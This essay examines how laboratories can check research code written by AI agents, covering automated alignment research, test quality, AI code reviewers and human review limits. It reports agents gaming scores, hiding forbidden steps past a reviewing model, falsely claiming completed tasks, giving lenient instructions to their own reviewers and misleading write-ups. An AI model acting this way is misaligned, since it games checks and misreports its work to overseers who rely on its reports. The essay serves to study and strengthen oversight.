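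Agents make this problem worse if copies of one model write all ten experiments, since the copies may all make the same mistake. Other shared causes, such as an assumption every experiment makes about how models behave, are harder to see than a common harness.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this process has usually worked in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but has worked less well in psychology. But a lab that wrongly declares a powerful model safe may discover its mistake only after the model has done serious harm.

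This argument is about the future, and today's evidence supports only parts of it. Agents do produce misleading work without planning to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. In other tests they cite, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. But they also say many current errors are relatively easy to catch. The two rejected papers fit this, because their reviewers found them bizarre and unclear, whereas the argument predicts research that looks compelling but is wrong.

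Those reviewers were unusual, though, because they had spent months on the same question and were willing to review one paper in depth. A safety team with a hundred agent-written experiments to assess before a release would not have that much time or expertise for each one.

### What a clear score changes

The best counterexample is a project in which agents did far better than experienced researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one with the aim that the student will do better than its teacher. This setup is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are.

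The measure of success was the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when it learns from correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and a student trained on correct answers gets 80%. A student that learned from the teacher and scored 70% would recover half the gap, or 0.5.

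Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents spent another five days, or 800 hours of combined work, and reached 0.97. In the example above, these results would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The cost was about $18,000.

The agents also looked for ways to score well without solving the problem. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, so it told the student to choose that and ignored the teacher. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best, much as Epoch AI's agents did, or found ways to learn the correct answers from the scoring system. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they predicted none of these tricks, and that the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved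 cheating.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high even without cheating. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so they were choosing methods with the same test that produced their final score. Trying the methods on other tasks is a fairer check. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human result. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. Anthropic also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production systems. The method gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance, but the researchers tested only this one and suspect that they set up the trial badly.

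The agents made a real discovery about small models, though it hasn't yet proved useful on a large one. People could establish both facts without reading all the code because they had new data and a number to compare.

A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), applied the same approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and answering dangerous requests. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce each behaviour in small models. The agents' score combined three to five tests and fell to zero if any one of them failed to improve, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a flaw in a single test. The researchers also kept one test hidden for each behaviour, and the top-scoring method improved on the original model in all ten hidden tests.

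Their set-up addresses the problem that made the interpretability experiment fail. Before each training run, the agent has to write a short paper describing its method, and it can't change the description after seeing the result. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 compares the description with the code. It rejects the method if the two differ in any important way or if the description leaves out something a reader would need to repeat the work. If the agent edits the code after approval, it needs approval again. The researchers still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded them. Some of those agents had hidden a forbidden step and initially passed the review.

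Both projects used crisp tasks, so they don't refute Bowkis and colleagues. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because, unlike most problems in the field, it has a single, objective measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason to start with behaviour that existing tests can measure. The remaining disagreement is about how much safety research people can turn into scored tasks. Going from one problem to ten suggests the amount is larger than a sceptic might have thought. But someone still has to make the fuzzy judgement of whether a model that does well on all ten tests is safe.

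The scoring also has to be right. Anthropic expects the main difficulty to shift from having ideas and running experiments to designing evaluations that people can trust. If agents spent 800 hours trying to lower the rate of dangerous answers reported by the invented harness above, they could succeed by making the model's answers longer. Each agent would still report its score accurately, and the code might still match every description.

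## What can tests, AI reviewers and people each catch?

A laboratory can check an agent's code by running tests, having another AI model review it, or having a person read it. Agents now often write the tests and review the code too, so the same misunderstanding can get past more than one check.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

A test catches an error only if somebody thought to check for it and wrote down the right expected answer. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for an evaluation harness that counts timeouts as failures. The agent misreads the request and leaves timeouts out of the score. It then writes this test, in which `None` stands for a timeout:

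```python
def test_accuracy():
    replies = ["right", "right", "right", "wrong", None]
    assert accuracy(replies) == 0.75
```

The program counts three right answers out of four, so the test passes. Under the rule the researcher asked for, the score is three out of five, or 0.60. If someone later corrects the program, this test will fail and make the correction look like a regression.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compares tests that language models wrote in the same session as their code with tests they wrote in a fresh session. Five models wrote short Python programs, and the study kept those that ran but gave wrong answers, leaving out any with obvious faults. The same models then wrote tests, and a fault counted as found only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the same session as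 the code found about 14% of the faults, while those written in a fresh session with only the task description found 25%.

Seeing the faulty code made the models' tests worse. Adding the task description to the code hardly helped, and prompting the models to reason step by step didn't make up the difference. Even a deliberately vague description led to better tests than the faulty code did.

The tests ran nearly every line of the programs either way. High coverage, the share of lines that tests run, doesn't guarantee thorough testing, because a test can run a line and still expect the wrong result. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also reports only a weak link between coverage and bugs found when models write tests from buggy code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models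 wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

It therefore helps to have one session write the tests from the specification and another write the code. But even the models that never saw the code missed three quarters of the faults. Most of these models were small, and the faults were chosen to be difficult, so a leading model would probably do better. Somebody still has to check the tests' expected answers, as *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes from a similar experiment.

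Tests can also pass because they never run the new code. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one job while it waits for another. The agent added new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old functions.

Greenblatt also finds that agents avoid end-to-end tests, which run a whole program, and prefer narrow tests of single functions that they can be confident will pass. In the invented pipeline with twelve task types, narrow tests missed an error that sent the chain of thought to the grader for one type. An end-to-end test that recorded what the grader received for each type could have caught it.

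Luu says in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that language models make it easier than ever to reach a given level of quality, yet software seems worse than ever. An agent can write a thousand tests in an afternoon, but they are of little use if they all check the wrong things.

### Checks suited to research code

Nobody can write down the expected result of a new experiment, but researchers can run the same code on a problem whose answer they already know.

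In the invented evaluation of dangerous requests, the harness counted cut-off replies as refusals, so it reported that 6% of replies were dangerous when the true rate was 12%. A researcher could test the harness by writing 100 replies, 12 of them dangerous, and checking whether it reports 12%. This test catches the bug only if some of the dangerous replies are cut off, because the harness scores short, complete replies correctly.

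The researcher also has to compare the right numbers. *Tests All Passed, But AI Still Wrote Wrong Code*, an essay about an OpenAI report on scientific computing, describes an agent's rewrite of a statistics package called bayesm. The rewrite had an overall correlation of 0.991, which looks nearly perfect, but when researchers checked it with known inputs, 11 of the 14 main estimates were outside the allowed error. Correlation can hide such errors because it ignores scale. If the right values are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a program returns 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1, though every value is wrong.

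Shuffling the labels can reveal a leak between training and test data. Before the pipeline splits a dataset, the researcher shuffles the answers so that they no longer match the questions. With four equally common answers, a model can then only guess, and should get about 25% of the test questions right. Suppose a bug also puts a fifth of the test questions into the training set. A model that memorises the shuffled answers to those questions scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 25% = 40%, which is 15 points higher than it would score without the leak. The check can't show whether the model saw the same questions, with their real answers, in an earlier round of training.

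A researcher can check whether training code works at all by training a model on the same 20 or so examples until it should have memorised them. If the model still gets, say, six of them wrong, the code probably isn't adjusting it properly. For example, the code may have left part of the model frozen by mistake. This check won't reveal wrong labels, because a model can memorise wrong answers too.

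Another option is to have someone who hasn't seen the scoring code write a second version from the same specification. If the two programs give different scores for the same answers, at least one is wrong. Suppose each has a 10% chance of a serious error. If the errors are independent, the chance that both programs have one is 1%, and two unrelated errors would usually give different scores. But if half of the errors come from a sentence in the specification that everyone misreads in the same way, there is about a 5% chance that both programs will give the same wrong score. Two copies of one model may well misread the specification in the same way, so it is better to have a person or a different model write the second version.

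Liu recommends ablation, removing the part that supposedly causes an effect. If a new training method gives the same gain with its key step switched off, something else is responsible. Ablation could have exposed the lucky reruns in Epoch AI's test, as long as the version without the key step got as many reruns. Liu also recommends fixing the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, so that others can repeat a run exactly. Repeating a run exactly makes a known bug easier to track down, but it doesn't reveal a silent one, because the second run will give the same wrong answer.

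The simplest check is often to read some raw transcripts, meaning the prompts, the model's full replies and the scores. In the invented evaluation, 60 of the 1,000 replies were dangerous answers that the harness had counted as refusals. A random sample of 50 replies has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.94⁵⁰) of including at least one of them, and a reader doesn't need to understand the code to see that the score is wrong. But a small sample will usually miss a rare error, as with the grader inputs.

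### How many bugs do AI reviewers find?

Anthropic found that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, before they reached users. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so this is a real gain, but the other two thirds would have got past the reviewer too. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raises. The analysis also covers only bugs that caused a noticeable incident, and a silent error in a training run might never cause one.

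*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged and missed the other half, which people reported and fixed later. For each bug, the AI reviewer got a copy of the project and the proposed change that had introduced the bug, with no hint that there was one. It ranked the problems it found and succeeded if the bug was among its top five.

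| Reviewer | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people missed in review | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

People score 50% because Yang and colleagues built the benchmark with equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed, so this figure doesn't measure how good people are at reviewing. The 64.2% is more informative because it shows that the model can find most of the bugs that people missed in these projects. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. However, the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it can't measure how well AI reviewers detect errors that nobody notices.

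The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and changes that mixed file types. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or running the program. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from a large company's private code, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the change. The chain-of-thought error in the invented pipeline would be hard to find for the same reason.

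Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching. A prompt that encouraged AI reviewers to explore more improved their performance by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%.

People were better than the models at catching maintainability problems, but worse at catching severe bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), another benchmark of AI reviewers, points out that judgements about design depend on the author's intent and on context outside the change, and that even experts disagree about them.

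The combined figure of 82.1% is based on the assumption that people with an AI reviewer would still find everything they had found without one. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews drew expert developers' attention to different parts of the code. The developers found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase, and they saved no time.

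### How write-ups mislead AI reviewers

A reviewer usually sees an agent's description of its work as well as the code. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading description or comment. Greenblatt, in his post for Redwood Research, says this is a persistent problem on hard tasks. When he tells a second copy of the model to be critical and not to trust existing write-ups, its account of fairly simple work is reasonably accurate. But on harder work, reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading write-up even though he had told them to look for exactly that kind of cheating.

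Reviewers missed cheating much more often when they weren't told to look for it. They also accepted poor excuses from agents that had skipped part of a task, such as that they had left the work for later or had run out of time, when there was no time limit. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made their reviews more lenient.

Greenblatt also found that a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to how much an agent had achieved, partly because agents that cheated did less but looked better. This is a serious problem if the reviewer chooses between several attempts. If nine honest attempts get ratings of between 5 and 7 out of 10, and a tenth gets a 9 by faking its results, a system that keeps the highest-rated attempt will keep the fake one.

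A human reviewer in a hurry might also accept the same kind of write-up. A contributor to RustQC, a set of tools for checking genetic data, found that when an agent's results didn't match the reference, the agent would write a long technical explanation of why the difference was scientifically reasonable.

One way around this is to withhold the write-up from the reviewer, as Sumner did when porting Bun. Another is to ask the reviewer about one specific problem. Liu describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built AI monitors to look for reward hacking. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the cheating. If 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, such a monitor will catch 16 to 18 of them and also flag about 49 honest runs. People then have to read around 66 transcripts instead of 1,000, but somebody first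 has to know which kind of cheating to ask about.

### Why people can't read all of it

People read unfamiliar code slowly because much of what they need to know is outside the lines they are reading. To judge one line, a reader may have to open the function it calls, find out what the data looks like and work out why the author chose that approach. Someone who wrote the code by hand can often explain these choices, but if an agent wrote it, there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic similarly says that fixing other people's bugs is slow because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar context in mind.

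Suppose a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and a colleague writes 200 lines a day. The review takes half an hour. If the colleague starts using agents and produces eight times as much, as the typical Anthropic engineer did, reading the 1,600 lines written each day takes four hours. To finish in half an hour, the reviewer would have to read 3,200 lines an hour, or about one line every 1.1 seconds. These reading speeds are invented, and some of the extra lines will be tests or comments that need less attention. But one person could keep up only if reading became much faster or most of the new code were much less important.

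A reviewer who reads quickly also needs to know the subject. When RustQC processed one set of yeast data, it reported that about 86% of the genetic material came from between genes, when in fact about 86% came from the working parts of genes. A biologist would probably notice the error at once, but a programmer who had never studied genetics could read the whole program without finding the number odd. In an AI experiment, a programmer may see that `return False` handles an empty reply neatly, but only someone who knows how models answer dangerous requests would realise that the longest and worst replies will be cut off.

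### What developers say they understand

A survey published in October 2026 suggests that companies are releasing code they don't fully understand. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted it for Undo, which sells debugging tools, according to *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (InfoQ, 2026). It covered 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the leaders said their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. They also said that 35% of AI-generated code went into production before their teams fully understood it.

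Undo has an obvious stake in these results. The leaders were describing other people's time and understanding, and Stokel-Walker gives no figures from before the companies adopted AI. Engineers who maintain a trading platform may always have spent longer debugging than writing code. So the survey is better evidence that these leaders are worried than that AI has increased debugging time.

A second survey has a similar conflict of interest, because its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI reviewer. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% of the 377 engineers and managers surveyed said developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand. Yet 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change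 would affect the rest of the system.

Public records suggest that people review less than they say they do. Amplifying, an index of coding agents' activity on GitHub, shows no human reviewer for 54.5% of merged pull requests from agents. This is an early figure from only 268 pull requests, and a developer may read a change without leaving a formal review. The survey and the index also cover different groups, since many GitHub projects are not run by companies.

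Developers may also understand less of their own code when AI helps write it. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* reports a study in which AI assistance cut the odds of explaining code correctly by nearly half. If four in five developers could explain their code without AI (odds of 4 to 1), halving the odds to 2 to 1 would mean about two in three could. Comprehension fell most on the tasks where AI helped most.

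### What people still need to oversee

Researchers who can't read everything can start with the design of the experiment. An AI reviewer can confirm that a program carries out the planned comparison, but somebody has to decide whether the comparison answers the question. In the two rejected papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the code ran as intended, and the problems came from early choices of data and method. Checking the design takes little reading, and a person who does it before the agent starts can still fix mistakes easily.

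The grader and the scoring code deserve a line-by-line review. They are usually a small part of the codebase, but they affect every result. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 lines the lab merged in a week determined how a training run scored answers. At 400 lines an hour, a person could read those 200 lines in half an hour, while reading all 10,000 would take 25 hours. Automatic checks can catch some known errors, as OpenAI's detector for exposed chains of thought does. The reviewer should also check the grader's inputs, since the fault may be in code that nobody thinks of as part of the grader.

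Someone also has to check that each claim in a write-up matches the script behind it. If a report has five main numbers, a person can ask the agent which script, settings and data file produced each one, then read those scripts and rerun them. This is much less work than reading all 40 scripts in a project, and it would have helped the hobbyist who abandoned the interpretability experiment. But it won't reveal a test that the agent skipped, so the person should also compare the results with the original plan.

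Finally, a person has to decide when to discard a prototype, because agents tend not to do this by themselves. When Greenblatt or an AI reviewer pointed out that an experiment didn't do what he had asked, the agent was often very reluctant to remove it and would find a reason to keep it, such as calling it a control. A researcher can decide in advance when to discard the prototype, for example before anyone uses its results to decide whether to release a model. Agents have made it easier to replace a prototype, because they may need only a day to write a new version. The researcher can then give the new version a proper design and keep the old one to compare results.

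### Could people stop reading the code?

Many developers expect line-by-line review to become unnecessary, just as programmers already trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce. Recent trends support this expectation. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the share of bugs found by the best model rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that it expected Claude's code to be better than its engineers' code within a year. If that happens, a person who reads every line may mostly add delay.

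CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes now go out without human review. CodeRabbit counts the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews that engineer's changes until their record improves. For changes to payments, access rules and databases, Gill would still want a review by an engineer who owns that part of the system.

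This policy makes sense where defects get noticed. But in a research pipeline, an engineer could break a grader and keep a perfect record because nobody would notice the defect. The comparison with compilers has a similar weakness. A compiler has a precise specification and millions of users who would notice if it often went wrong, but a new experiment has neither.

A laboratory could get better evidence by planting errors in copies of its own pipelines. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a grader that reads more than it should or a harness that drops long replies, and the laboratory shouldn't tell the AI reviewers what to look for. If the reviewers caught all 300 planted errors, the laboratory could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of errors of that kind, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If it planted only 30 and they caught them all, it could only be that confident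 that they miss fewer than about 10%. People should review the same code for comparison, because they will miss some errors too.

Planted errors are limited to those somebody thought of. A laboratory could also choose some real changes at random, skip the usual human review for them, and a few months later have specialists audit both the reviewed and unreviewed changes in depth. If serious errors were no more common in the unreviewed changes, people could stop reading that kind of code. That might happen for dashboards well before it does for graders. Few organisations can make this comparison, since only 22% of respondents to the CodeRabbit survey said that theirs tracks the defects that reach production.
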